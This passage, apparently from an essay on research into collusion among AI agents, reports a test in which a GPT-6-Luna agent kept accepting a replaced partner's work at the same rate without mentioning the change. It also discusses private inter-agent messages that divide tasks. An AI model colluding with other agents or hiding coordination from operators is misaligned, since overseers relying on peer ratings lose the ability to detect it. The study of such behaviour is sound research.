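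Telling agents that another agent has been replaced may not change how they treat the replacement. In one test, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna colluder that its partner was new and remembered nothing. The colluder accepted 73% of the newcomer's work, the same as without the notice, and mentioned the replacement in none of its 146 explanations.

Cooperation and collusion are no easier to tell apart here than they were among the translators. As an example of unprompted collusion, Nakamura and colleagues quote a private message in which one agent claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" This could also be sensible teamwork. Under their definition, it is collusion only if it leaves the group worse off than it would otherwise have been. An operator who has only the agents' ratings of each other can't make that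 comparison.
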